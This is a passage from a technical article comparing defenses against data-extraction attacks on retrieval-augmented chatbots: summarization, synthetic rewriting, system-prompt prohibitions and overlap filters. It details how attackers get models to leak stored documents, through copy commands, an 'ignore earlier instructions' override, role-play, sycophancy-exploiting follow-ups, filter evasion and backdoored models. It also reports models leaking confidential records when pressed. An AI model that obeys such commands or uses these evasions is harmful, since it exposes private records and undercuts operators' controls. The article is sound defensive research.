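A second model adds a call for every passage, so an operator might instead tell the answering model to summarize. The Summary defense in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues does this with an instruction, placed before the query and the passages, to summarize the documents instead of restating them and to include only what is needed to answer the query.

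This version costs less to run but is structurally weaker. A separate summarizer removes text from the answering model's input, so no command can recover it. With an instruction, the full passages remain in the input alongside the attacker's command to repeat them, so the protection depends on which instruction the model follows.

Even so, it worked well in the benchmark, reducing the overlap between answers and passages in both wording and meaning for all six attacks. Qi and colleagues published exact figures for two further medical datasets, one in Chinese and one in Vietnamese. The table shows the average word overlap between answers and retrieved passages, as a percentage.

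| Attack | Chinese, no defense | Chinese, Summary | Vietnamese, no defense | Vietnamese, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 60.7 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 4.17 |
| DGEA | 53.4 | 20.8 | 99.0 | 12.9 |
| IKEA | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.11 |

The fall from 100 to 4.17 on the Vietnamese data is the best result for any summarization defense, but it comes from the easiest attack to stop. The attack sends a string of random tokens, which contains no question, so a model trying to summarize only relevant material has nothing to summarize. The same attack still produced an overlap of 36.1% on the Chinese data. An instruction that nearly eliminates copying in one language but leaves more than half of it in another isn't dependable, whatever the reason for the difference. Retrieval hardly changed, as expected, since the defense acts after it.

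IKEA's results are weak evidence about the defense, because IKEA uses no copy command and its overlap was already close to zero. The scoring formula lowers it further. For attacks with a copy command, the formula adds up one comparison per passage. For IKEA, it makes only one comparison per query, between the whole answer and all the passages joined together, but still divides by the number of passages. Under this formula, with four passages per query, IKEA could score no more than 25% even if the answer copied everything.

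### Why *ALDEN* found almost no protection

*ALDEN*, by contrast, reports that summarization did not substantially reduce the total number of leaked pieces or the number of distinct ones. The experiment used a separate model, Llama 2 70B, to summarize each retrieved document in light of the query. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to sensitive words often surviving the rewording.

The attack accounts for much of the difference. *ALDEN* adds its copy command to a fluent question on a likely topic, such as the causes of stroke. Because the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, the summarizer is likely to keep most of their content. It is less likely to do so when the query consists of random tokens or DGEA's gibberish. If the summarizer also received the copy command, as it probably did in the 2024 test, the command would have made it even more likely to keep everything.

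The benchmark and *ALDEN* also use different metrics. The benchmark averages how much of the wording comes through, so an answer that conveys every fact in half the words scores much lower. *ALDEN* counts the pieces of private text that the attacker recovers, and a shortened piece can still count. A summarizer can therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second with the same output. *ALDEN*'s count is more relevant to a medical store, but the paper presents these results only as a chart and does not measure the effect on answer quality.

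The results of both experiments are valid. An instruction to summarize works well to stop a model from reciting text in response to a meaningless query, but a summary written in response to a sensible question has to include the answer.

### What a useful summary has to keep

Dana's record shows the problem. The table gives three queries that could retrieve it and what a good summarizer would do with each.

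| Query | The summary keeps | The summary drops |
|---|---|---|
| Random web text about garden furniture | Nothing | Everything |
| Can ibuprofen cause shaking in someone on lithium? | Lithium, ibuprofen, the tremor, the doctor's advice | Name, age, job, city |
| Can a school bus driver keep working while taking lithium for bipolar disorder? | The job, the diagnosis, the drug, the tremor | The knee, possibly the name and city |

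The third question could come from a worried driver or from someone who wants to know which school bus drivers have a psychiatric diagnosis. The summarizer can't tell which, and in either case it should keep the job and the diagnosis because the question is about them. In a small town, those two details may be enough to identify Dana.

No summarizer, however good, can withhold a private fact from an attacker without also failing a legitimate user who asks the same question. Let $s(q, d)$ be the summary of passage $d$ given query $q$, and let $a(q, d)$ be the part of the correct answer that comes from that passage. The summary is useful only if the model can work out $a(q, d)$ from $s(q, d)$. But the attacker chooses $q$ and can pick a question whose answer is the private fact. Every useful summary must then contain that fact in some wording.

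Summaries still limit what each query reveals. An attacker who asks about bus drivers learns nothing about Dana's knee without sending another question. This slows bulk copying but offers little protection against someone who knows what to look for.

To protect Dana, the operator would have to remove or blur the identifying details before any query arrives, so that no query can recover them.

### SAGE

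SAGE (Synthetic Attribute-based Generation with agent-based refinement) replaces every passage in the store with a synthetic one. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), some of whom also ran the summarization test, introduced it in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*. The operator runs it once, offline, in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads five sample records and lists the attributes that matter in this kind of data. For the medical dialogues, it lists ten, including symptoms, medical history and treatment options. A model then fills in these attributes for each record, and another writes a new dialogue from the filled-in list without seeing the original wording, so details outside the list tend to be lost.

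The second stage removes private details left over from the first. One model compares the new dialogue with the original and checks for names and contact details, sensitive attributes, and combinations of facts that could identify someone. A second model revises the text, and the two repeat this until the first labels the result safe, which took 2.7 rounds on average for the medical data. In one of the paper's examples, the original patient is 25, has been married for five years and has lost her right fallopian tube after an ectopic pregnancy. The first stage drops the marriage but keeps her age. The second makes the remaining details vaguer but leaves enough for a doctor to give advice.

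When a query arrives, the system finds the best-matching original and hands the model its synthetic counterpart.

#### The attack results

Zeng and colleagues attacked the original store, several paraphrased versions of it, and the SAGE version. They used the medical dialogues and Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from the Enron emails. The table shows the results when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The targeted columns count pieces of the target information, and the untargeted column counts passages from which the output copied at least 10 tokens.

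| Version of the store | Medical, targeted | Wikipedia, targeted | Medical, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 167 | 49 |
| Simple paraphrase | 42 | 28 | 33 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 15 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o with a privacy checklist | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| SAGE, first stage only | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| SAGE, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing alone is not enough. But a single pass by GPT-4o with SAGE's privacy checklist does nearly as well as the full method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling a capable model exactly what to remove.

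Unlike the query-time defenses, SAGE gives the answering model only synthetic text, so even a perfect attack on the model's output can recover only that text. Zeng and colleagues therefore estimated a worst case for any query without running an attack, by comparing 100 synthetic records from each dataset directly with the originals. They found no leaked personal data in the Wikipedia set. In the medical set, one record leaked target information and one was too close to the original in wording.

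The zeros in the medical columns still don't prove that no facts leaked. A medical leak counted only if the output repeated at least 10 tokens of the original, and output based on rewritten passages will rarely do that, whatever facts it contains. The Wikipedia column is more convincing because a phone number is either there or not, but it is also an easy case. The researchers had inserted the personal data at the ends of sentences about unrelated subjects, so a rewriter could delete it without harming any answer. In a medical record, the sensitive words are often the useful ones. For example, SAGE's checklist of attributes to obscure includes health status, which a medical chatbot needs.

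#### Did the answers suffer?

Zeng and colleagues report that answers from SAGE's synthetic store were as good as answers from the original store, or better. On the medical data, the ROUGE-L score was 0.094 with SAGE, 0.095 with a simple paraphrase, 0.079 with the original store, and 0.077 with no retrieval. Retrieval from the original store added almost nothing in this test, so the result can't show that SAGE preserves the benefit of retrieval.

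The Wikipedia results are more informative because retrieval roughly doubled the scores there. On two of the four sets of general-knowledge questions, SAGE matched or beat the original store. On the other two, it kept about 78% and 68% of the gain from retrieval. That loss is moderate and far smaller than the loss from summaries in the earlier medical test, though the data and models differ.

### VAGUE-Gate

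*VAGUE-Gate* (Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues, 2025) leaves most of each passage unchanged and rewrites only the sentences that contain private information. Each sentence is labeled public, sensitive or confidential. A language model rewrites the sensitive and confidential ones, dropping or generalizing specific facts, and further passes paraphrase the result into vaguer language. In the paper's example, a named 57-year-old man with a stated body mass index, who lost 12 pounds after a diabetes diagnosis in 2020, becomes a middle-aged patient with long-standing diabetes who lost significant weight.

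A setting called ε controls the method's strength. The method is meant to drop each fact with probability 1 − ε, and as ε gets smaller, it paraphrases more, up to four rounds. At ε = 0.3, the chance of dropping a fact is 70%, and three rounds of paraphrasing follow. At this setting, Hemmat and colleagues report 70% less lexical leakage than in a plain RAG system. Leakage of meaning, which a language model graded from 1 to 5, fell by 1.6 or 1.8 points (the paper gives both figures). The answers kept 91% of their faithfulness to the source.

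#### The claimed guarantee

Hemmat and colleagues also claim that their method satisfies local differential privacy, which would mean it is not a heuristic defense. Under this form of differential privacy, changing a single fact in the input can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.35 for ε = 0.3.

The dropping rule doesn't meet the definition. Take Dana's record and a copy without the word "lithium". The first has a 30% chance of producing an output that mentions lithium, and the second has no chance unless the model invents the word. If it doesn't, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and an attacker who sees the word knows which record was in the store. At ε = 1, the method keeps every fact and so gives no protection, while the definition would still limit the ratio to about 2.7. Differential privacy needs a rule that sometimes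 produces the same output from both records, for instance by adding false facts as well as dropping true ones.

The published algorithm also uses a language model to do the dropping, rather than a controlled random draw. The model's prompt includes ε and an instruction to match that level of vagueness, and the model runs at its most deterministic setting. VAGUE-Gate may well be useful, but the evidence for it is experimental, as it is for the other defenses here.

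### Leakage and cost in the 2026 benchmark

Qi and colleagues compared SAGE and VAGUE-Gate with the Summary defense and a protective system prompt. They measured how close the answers came to the passages in meaning, averaged over all their attacks. SAGE did best, with an average of 53.1 on a scale where identical meaning would score 100. VAGUE-Gate gave only moderate protection, which they attribute to the context it leaves around each blurred detail.

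A score of 53.1 doesn't mean that 53% of the store leaked, since harmless answers also score above zero. The comparison is also an odd test of SAGE and VAGUE-Gate, which are designed to remove personal data, because neither dataset it used contains any. Qi and colleagues ran it only on the Harry Potter questions and the Pokémon encyclopedia, since rewriting the larger datasets would have taken too long and cost too much. An encyclopedia's value lies in its facts, and a competitor can still extract any facts that the rewrite keeps for readers.

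The benchmark's cost estimates for SAGE cover all four English datasets.

| Dataset | Passages | Estimated cost | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 1,300 | $1.60 | About 2 hours |
| Harry Potter | 26,000 | $34 | About 30 hours |
| HealthCareMagic | 112,000 | $218 | More than 10 days |
| Enron emails | 517,000 | $6,097 | More than 10 days |

Each medical dialogue costs about 0.2 cents, somewhat less than the 0.3 cents Zeng and colleagues reported. An Enron email costs about 1.2 cents because the process uses about 44,000 tokens per email.

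Qi and colleagues conclude that these costs limit SAGE's practicality for large stores. That seems too pessimistic for a company with half a million sensitive emails, which could easily spend more than $6,100 on a single legal review. The processing time is a bigger obstacle if the contents change often, since every new or edited document must go through both stages before the chatbot can use it. Using a weak rewriting model to save money can also reduce answer quality. When Zeng and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for the first stage, the medical answers were worse than with no retrieval at all.

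## System prompts that forbid repeating the documents

An operator can forbid the model to repeat the retrieved passages instead of telling it to summarize them. The medical chatbot's system prompt might say that the retrieved conversations are confidential and that the model must decline any request to print them. This adds a few dozen words to each query and needs no second model. The defense depends on the model following the operator's rule even when a user asks it to repeat the passages.

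Operators can supplement the prohibition with worked examples that show the model how to answer a question or refuse a request. They can also use delimiters, such as tags or labeled lines, to separate the passages and the user's message from their own instructions. In the sandwich defense, they put rules after the user's message so that the attacker's text doesn't come last.

### A 2024 test with a follow-up message

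Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, tested these measures in March 2024 on seven commercial models and three open ones. All ten models are now obsolete, so the rates they measured are only of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much the result depends on the model and on the attacker's persistence.

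The models answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine, with two relevant documents of about 100 words each in the prompt. In the first message, the attacker asked a real question, then asked the model to print the documents and the operator's instructions. In the second, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten to do so and asked again. This exploits sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give in when a user challenges them. An attempt counted as successful if the answer reproduced the documents, the instructions or both almost completely (a ROUGE-L recall of 0.90).

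With no defense, the first message succeeded 17.7% of the time and the second 86.2%. Against GPT-4, the rates were 1.6% and 99.9%, so a test with single messages would have made it look nearly safe. In a smaller run, the second message succeeded 47.2% of the time when it only repeated the request, compared with 86.5% when it also included the complaint.

These rates count leaks of the operator's instructions as well as leaks of documents, and only the documents come from the knowledge base. Across all ten models, documents leaked in 14% of cases after the first message and 75% after the second, while instructions leaked in 9% and 79%. The gap between the overall rate and the document rate was widest for Cohere's Command R, where the second message succeeded 97.5% of the time but obtained the documents only 59% of the time. To use the follow-up, the attacker must also send an extra message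 for each pair of documents.

#### Each defense alone and in combination

The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, after each message. Most of the published group averages leave out one model, so the averages here include all seven commercial models and all three open ones.

| Defense | Commercial, first message | Commercial, second message | Open, first message | Open, second message |
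|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 | 19 | 94 |
| Worked examples | 22 | 76 | 34 | 87 |
| Prohibition | 11 | 40 | 21 | 98 |
| Instructions and user's text in separate turns | 14 | 78 | 13 | 89 |
| Rules after the user's text | 9 | 80 | 9 | 96 |
| Delimiters | 26 | 89 | 17 | 98 |
| The five above together | 5 | 30 | 4 | 95 |
| Answers in a fixed JSON format | 4 | 70 | 16 | 71 |
| Query rewriting | 0 | 56 | 1 | 77 |
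| All seven together | 0 | 5 | 3 | 56 |

Against the second message, the prohibition was the most effective single defense for commercial models. The attack still succeeded 40% of the time on average, but results varied widely by model. Its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.5% on GPT-4, from 84.6% to 0.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 69.9% to 8.5% on Claude 2.1, but only from 43.2% to 41.0% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. On Cohere's two models, the rate stayed at 90% or more. The prohibition didn't help at all on the open models.

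The poor results for the other prompt changes are partly due to how Agarwal and colleagues built them. Their worked examples showed ordinary questions and answers rather than refusals, and an answer that revealed the examples counted as a leak. Their delimiters labeled each section of the prompt, but they included no instruction to ignore commands inside the user's section. In the sandwich defense, the text after the user's message contained rules about style and accuracy but not confidentiality. Only the combination of all seven defenses put the prohibition last, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that position.

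Agarwal and colleagues also tried training a model to refuse, by fine-tuning Microsoft's small phi-3-mini on more than 1,300 extraction attempts, each paired with a polite refusal. Without other defenses, the second message still succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 95.5% before the training. With all seven defenses in place, the success rate was close to zero for both versions.

### Newer results, and the wording of the attack

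The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues includes a prohibition called System Block, which instructs the model not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved documents. System Block reduced copying and the attack success rate for every attack except IKEA, which never asks the model to copy anything. The benchmark shows these reductions only in a chart, so their exact sizes are unclear.

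A separate experiment compared four commands that attackers use to make a model copy its context: a bare request to repeat it, the same request preceded by an order to ignore all earlier instructions, a role-play, and detailed, multi-step directions for copying the text. The detailed directions succeeded most often, followed by the role-play, the bare request, and finally the order to ignore earlier instructions.

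Qi and colleagues explain that the override order often triggers the model's safety training. This makes sense because ordinary users have almost no reason to write such an order, and developers have seen it in many attacks. The model can therefore refuse it from its wording alone. A detailed request about how to lay out text resembles the work that people give language models every day, so the model has to recognize that the text is confidential in order to refuse.

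Testing a prohibition only against the crude command to ignore earlier instructions therefore makes it look more effective than it is. That command can trigger a refusal even when the operator has forbidden nothing, so a low attack success rate may have little to do with the prohibition.

#### Prohibitions in deployed applications

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. They tried to extract system prompts, not retrieved documents, and succeeded with 1,064 applications. About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an instruction against disclosure.

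The 136 applications that kept their prompts secret may have used protective instructions more often, so this percentage alone doesn't show that the instructions failed. But even if all 136 had one, about 553 of 689 protected applications, or 80%, leaked their prompts. The true rate is probably higher.

### Two instructions in one prompt

The results on system prompt theft are relevant to knowledge bases because, as *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) points out, both kinds of theft exploit the same weakness: the model processes the confidential text and the user's message together. A prohibition therefore competes with the attacker's command, and the model has to prioritize one of them.

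A conventional program can enforce such a rule in code, so a user who lacks permission to open a file can't open it by rephrasing the request. A language model generates its answer one token at a time from everything in the prompt. Markers show which text came from the operator and which from the user, but the model prioritizes the operator's text only because of a tendency learned in training. The strength of that tendency may vary between models, and a user's complaint can override it.

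Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives each earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential magnifies small differences in score, so a token that scores two points higher than another gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its weight. In successful attacks, the attacker's words tended to score higher than the prohibition, and attention moved further toward them early in the answer. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

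AREA, a defense designed to counteract the drift, provides better evidence that the drift causes leakage than the correlation between them, which doesn't prove causation. It adds a short sequence of learned vectors after the prohibition to pull the model's attention back to it. AREA matched the protection of the strongest existing defenses and kept the applications over 33% more usable on average. However, it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API can't install it.

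### Do better instruction-followers leak more?

In *LeakDojo*, models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared how often attacks triggered a leak in fourteen models with each model's score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.039), but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.85, so the relationship could be weak or strong.

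Two recent models with high scores, Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, leaked 88.3% and 83.2% of the ideal maximum number of passages under the *Pirates of the RAG* attack on the Enron emails. By contrast, *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that three standard copy commands succeeded at most 1% of the time on Gemma-2B-IT, a small model that responds poorly to such instructions.

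The pattern looks less general when each attack is considered separately. The table shows the percentage of queries that triggered a leak on the Enron emails for the six models that *LeakDojo* tested most fully.

| Model | IFEval score | Zeng's attack | *Pirates of the RAG* | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 92.5 | 88.5 | 100 | 61.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.5 | 31.7 | 88.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.5 | 14.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
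| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 99.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85.2 | 0.5 | 58.5 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 97.3 |

For the first two attacks, models with higher instruction-following scores mostly leak more. For RAG-Thief, the trend is reversed if anything. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest score and leaks on almost every RAG-Thief query, while GPT-5.1 leaks on only 4%. Zeng's command is a short, polite request, and the *Pirates of the RAG* command asks for a brief answer with the context pasted at the end. RAG-Thief's command instead insists that copying the context is critical. GPT-5.1 may treat that insistence as a sign of an attack, whereas models that follow instructions less well may comply only when the command is insistent.

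The ranking of commands also differs between studies. Qi and colleagues took their most successful command, the detailed directions, from the RAG-Thief paper, but GPT-5.1 almost never obeyed the RAG-Thief command in *LeakDojo*. The two studies used different models and perhaps different versions of the command. An operator therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because it refuses one wording.

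#### With a prohibition in the prompt

*LeakDojo* measured its correlation without a protective prompt, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested whether it persists with one. There is reason to doubt it, because a good instruction-follower should also be better at following the operator's prohibition. Suppose a model obeys a copy command with probability $p$ when nothing forbids it, and the prohibition prevents a share $q$ of those leaks. Then

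$$\text{leak rate} = p\,(1 - q)$$

Better instruction-following may raise both $p$ and $q$, so the leak rate could rise or fall. In the 2024 experiment, $p$ for the second message was close to 1 for both GPT-4 and Cohere's Command XL, but $q$ was 0.96 for GPT-4 and only 0.06 for Command XL. The undefended leak rate was therefore almost useless for predicting how well the prohibition would work.

Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's would raise $q$ directly. If developers consistently trained models this way, the models that follow instructions best could become the ones that leak least when a user tells them to copy the documents. GPT-4's result shows that a model can obey a request almost every time by default and almost never once the operator forbids it.

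*The Model's Tell* suggests that current models already have some of the information they would need to recognize extraction attacks. It describes a detector that appends a sentence announcing a leak to the user's message, then computes a score from the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. In eleven models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, a randomly chosen unseen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen normal question at least 94% of the time. The scores differ before the model starts its answer, although the model may still leak.

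However, the training has to be thorough. Fine-tuning phi-3-mini did not help on its own, and the applications that Yang and colleagues attacked in 2026 ran on commercial models that already had safety training. Attackers can also use training against the operator. When Peng and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a model through its training data, a one-sentence prohibition only reduced verbatim extraction from 97.0% to 94.6%.

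Even a model that always puts the operator's instructions first must recognize that a request breaks the rule. An attacker can disguise copying as a sorting or formatting task, which also got past *LeakDojo*'s query detector. IKEA avoids the conflict by asking ordinary questions, which the operator wants the model to answer from the passages.

### The cost to legitimate users

A prohibition requires little extra computation. The one in the 2024 experiment added 43 tokens to each query, compared with 273 for the worked examples. Its effect on answers is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues measured neither answer quality nor refusals of legitimate requests, so a system that refused every question would have achieved a perfect score in their test.

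Their prompt shows how this could happen. It tells the model to convey relevant information from the documents, then declares the documents confidential and tells the model to refuse requests for sensitive information from the prompt. Read literally, the second rule forbids much of what the first requires. The prompt doesn't specify that the model may use the documents to answer questions but may not copy them, so a cautious model may refuse legitimate questions.

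Some indirect evidence suggests that RAG systems still answer ordinary questions under these prompts. Qi and colleagues didn't measure how System Block affects legitimate users, but IKEA, whose queries resemble ordinary questions, kept a comparatively high success rate under it, and success in their benchmark requires an informative answer. Yang and colleagues studied defenses for system prompts rather than documents, and found that those based on prompt wording generally kept applications usable but gave limited protection.

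Neither result covers users who need exact wording. A tenant might ask a housing chatbot to quote the clause on ending a lease early, or a nurse might ask for the precise text of a dosing instruction. A strict prohibition requires the model to refuse or paraphrase, and paraphrasing a legal clause or a dose can introduce important errors. An operator could allow short quotations that answer a specific question, but attackers can request those too.

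For a store of private records, where users seldom need exact wording, a 43-token prohibition is worth including if the chosen model follows it. The operator should test this with polite, insistent and disguised extraction requests, and follow up after each refusal. The test should also include real questions and legitimate requests to quote, since a low leak rate may only mean that the model refuses too much.

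## Filters that block answers overlapping the documents

An output filter compares the model's draft answer with each retrieved passage. If the overlap with any passage exceeds a limit, the filter withholds the answer or blacks out the matching words. Ordinary program code runs this check after the model has written the answer, so unlike a prohibition, the filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

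The check takes little compute because each query involves only a few passages and no second model. It causes a short delay, since the system can't show the user any words it hasn't checked. Some filters, such as the one in the research system CanaryRAG, look for marker strings planted among the passages. The simplest kind looks for text from the passages themselves, so it relies on stolen text closely matching the wording of the stored text.

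### Measuring overlap

An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Let $G_n(p)$ be the set of n-grams in a passage $p$, and $G_n(y)$ the set in an answer $y$. The strictest n-gram filter acts if the two sets have any member in common. A more lenient one sets a limit $\tau$ on the share of the passage's n-grams that reappear in the answer, and acts when

$$\frac{|G_n(p) \cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(p)|} > \tau$$

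A small $n$ flags stock phrases such as "take two tablets a day", while a large $n$ lets longer fragments through.

A ROUGE-L filter instead uses the longest common sequence of words. If that sequence has $L$ words, recall is $L/|p|$, as before, and precision is $L/|y|$, where the bars stand for length in words. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{|p| + |y|}$$

The operator chooses recall or F1 and sets a limit, for example the 0.5 that many studies use to count leaks.

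Suppose the medical store holds this invented 20-word note about Dana, the patient in the earlier example: "Dana started lithium for bipolar disorder in May, and her hands began to shake after she took ibuprofen for pain." The model might give an attacker an exact copy. It might instead paraphrase the note: "Since May, a bipolar patient named Dana has taken lithium, and ibuprofen for pain later gave her a hand tremor." Or it might answer in Spanish: "Dana empezó a tomar litio para el trastorno bipolar en mayo, y las manos comenzaron a temblarle después de tomar ibuprofeno para el dolor."

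The note contains 13 runs of eight words (20 − 8 + 1), so the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Length in words | Shared 8-grams | Longest common sequence | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 20 | 13 of 13 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | 20 | 0 of 13 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spanish translation | 24 | 0 of 13 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The paraphrase shares "Dana", "lithium", "and", "ibuprofen", "for" and "pain" with the note, and its longest unbroken match is three words. The translation shares only "Dana" and "bipolar". All three answers reveal the patient's name, her illness and her medication for it, but each filter stops only the copy. Lowering the ROUGE-L limit to 0.25 would also stop this paraphrase, but it would block legitimate answers that repeat a quarter of a short passage. The translation would still pass, as would IKEA's answers, which share almost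 no wording with the passages.

A filter based on F1 can miss even an exact copy. If the model puts Dana's note at the end of a 200-word answer, F1 falls to 40/220 = 0.18, while recall stays at 1. Recall is therefore the safer choice, but it misses partial copies. The words "Dana started lithium for bipolar disorder in May" have a recall of only 0.40, although the 8-gram filter would catch them. Without "in May", the fragment passes both filters and still reveals the diagnosis.

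This weakness was known before anyone attacked RAG systems. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that completely stopped a model from repeating word sequences from its training data. Slight changes to the prompt, such as asking for a different style, still extracted memorized content.

### A filter against a tampered model

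Peng and colleagues tested an output filter against their own attack, which plants a hidden trigger in the model. The attack assumes that the operator installs a model whose training data the attacker has tampered with, which is a much stronger assumption than access to the chat window. They trained one version of the model to copy the retrieved text when the trigger appeared and another to paraphrase it.

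On one set of medical questions, the filter cut the copying version's success rate from 97.0% with no defense to 0.0%, but cut the paraphrasing version's only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

The zero follows from how the filter and a successful attack were defined. The filter blocked any output that shared more than 95% of its entities (names, organizations, dates and similar items picked out by a language-processing tool) with the source. A verbatim attack counted as successful under the same condition, so the filter removed exactly the outputs that would have counted as successes.

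A paraphrase counted as a theft if its overlap was above 61%, a threshold based on 100 samples that GPT-4 had judged. Paraphrases with an overlap between 61% and 95% therefore counted as thefts but passed the filter. The filter stopped about a third of the successful paraphrases, so those must have been above 95%. A limit of 61% would have reduced the success rate for paraphrases to zero as well, but it would also have blocked any honest answer that mentioned most of the entities in a source. Peng and colleagues did not measure how many honest answers their filter blocked at either level.

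These paraphrases were also fairly light, with an average ROUGE-L score of 0.66 across four medical datasets. A plain ROUGE-L filter with a limit of 0.5 would probably have stopped many of them, but an attacker who can ask for a looser paraphrase or a translation can easily evade it. A tampered model can even disguise its output. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGLeak* that three detection methods lowered the success rate of such an attack by at most 10 percentage points.

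### An eight-word guard and three questions

For their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues ran a test that needs no tampered model and counts facts as well as copied words. The store held 192 documents, a mix of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and the retriever returned three per query. For each document, people wrote three factual questions that the attacker never saw. After an attack, the researchers checked how many of the answers, which they call hidden facts, appeared in the text the attacker had collected.

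The guard protected documents that users were not allowed to quote. It searched each answer for any 8-gram from those documents, redacted the matching words and released the rest. Before comparing, it normalized the text to undo simple tricks such as extra symbols between words. The attacker had three queries and could adjust each one based on the text, redactions and refusals that came back.

The table shows the results as percentages. The copying column gives the share of attacks on Qwen3-8B that obtained at least 20 consecutive tokens from the document.

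| Defense | Copying, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 60.0 | 40.8 |
| Guard | 0.0 | 48.3 | 31.7 |
| Guard and summary prompt | 0.0 | 39.2 | 14.2 |
| Guard and access control | 0.0 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| All three | 0.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

The guard eliminated long copies, but the attacker still recovered 58 of 120 facts on Qwen3-8B, compared with 72 without the guard. That difference could be chance, because the attack reached only 40 documents. Access control had a larger effect because it kept the model from receiving documents the user had no right to see.

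The number of queries mattered even more. With the guard in place, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. With the smaller model, recovery rose from 3.3% after two queries to 31.7% after three. A single-query test would have made the guard look almost perfect. Recovery probably jumped because the early queries drew out copied text, which the guard blacked out, and the attacker then switched to a request that produced the facts in other words.

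#### How far to trust the 48.3%

This figure covers only the 40 of 96 documents that the retriever fetched in the test. The share of facts recovered from all 96 would be lower.

Some of the facts may also have come from the model's memory. On a separate set of questions, Qwen3-8B gave the expected answer 24.2% of the time without documents and 66.7% of the time with them. Under the guard, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so the lower figure may better indicate how much an attacker could recover from a private store. But the gap may instead exist because facts from scientific papers are harder to state in a few words.

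An error in the other direction partly offsets this, because the automatic count missed answers that did not appear in the expected form. Human raters checked a sample of 144 responses against their sources, and the automatic count found a fact in only 52% of the responses in which the raters saw some recovery.

The same raters, who did not know which model or defense had produced each response, judged how much of the source it revealed. On Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that revealed a substantial part of the source fell from 33.3% without the guard to 0.0% with it. On Phi-4-14B, it fell only from 66.7% to 38.9%, and the raters found that 8 of 18 guarded responses were still close to the original in wording. Each percentage comes from only 18 responses to two kinds of prompt, so the gap between the models is uncertain, but it suggests that a guard's protection depends on how readily the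 model rephrases the source text.

#### Ways around the guard, and ways to strengthen it

Normalization was essential. Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that compared the raw text, and attacked it by having the model insert separators into the copied words. Of the copies that succeeded with no guard, 95.7% got past the raw-text guard on Qwen3-8B and all did on Phi-4-14B, but none got past the guard that normalized the text.

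An attacker can also ask for a document in small pieces over several messages. A few copies got past the normalized guard this way (2.6% on Qwen3-8B and 7.7% on Phi-4-14B). A third version of the guard, which checked everything released so far in the conversation, blocked them all. But it can't check what was released in other conversations, so an attacker could start a new one or use a second account.

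Short fragments are harder to stop. In a run that used four other models and combined the guard with access control, between 16% and 27% of responses still contained five consecutive tokens from a document that users weren't allowed to quote. The phrase "lithium for bipolar disorder" in Dana's note is about that long. The operator could reduce $n$ from eight to four or five, but the guard would then black out many ordinary phrases.

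#### The effect on ordinary answers

The guard did little damage to ordinary answers. On those four models, it found a match in 7% to 17% of the answers to ordinary questions, but the average quality score fell by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 4% to 5% of answers became worse. This is a good reason to black out only the matching words, since withholding every answer with a match would have left up to 17% of ordinary questions unanswered.

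The experiment made this easier by labeling the documents a user could quote, so the guard could skip them. Many document stores have no such labels, and a guard that protects every document would also redact legitimate quotations, such as the tenant's lease clause.

#### Other defenses in the same test

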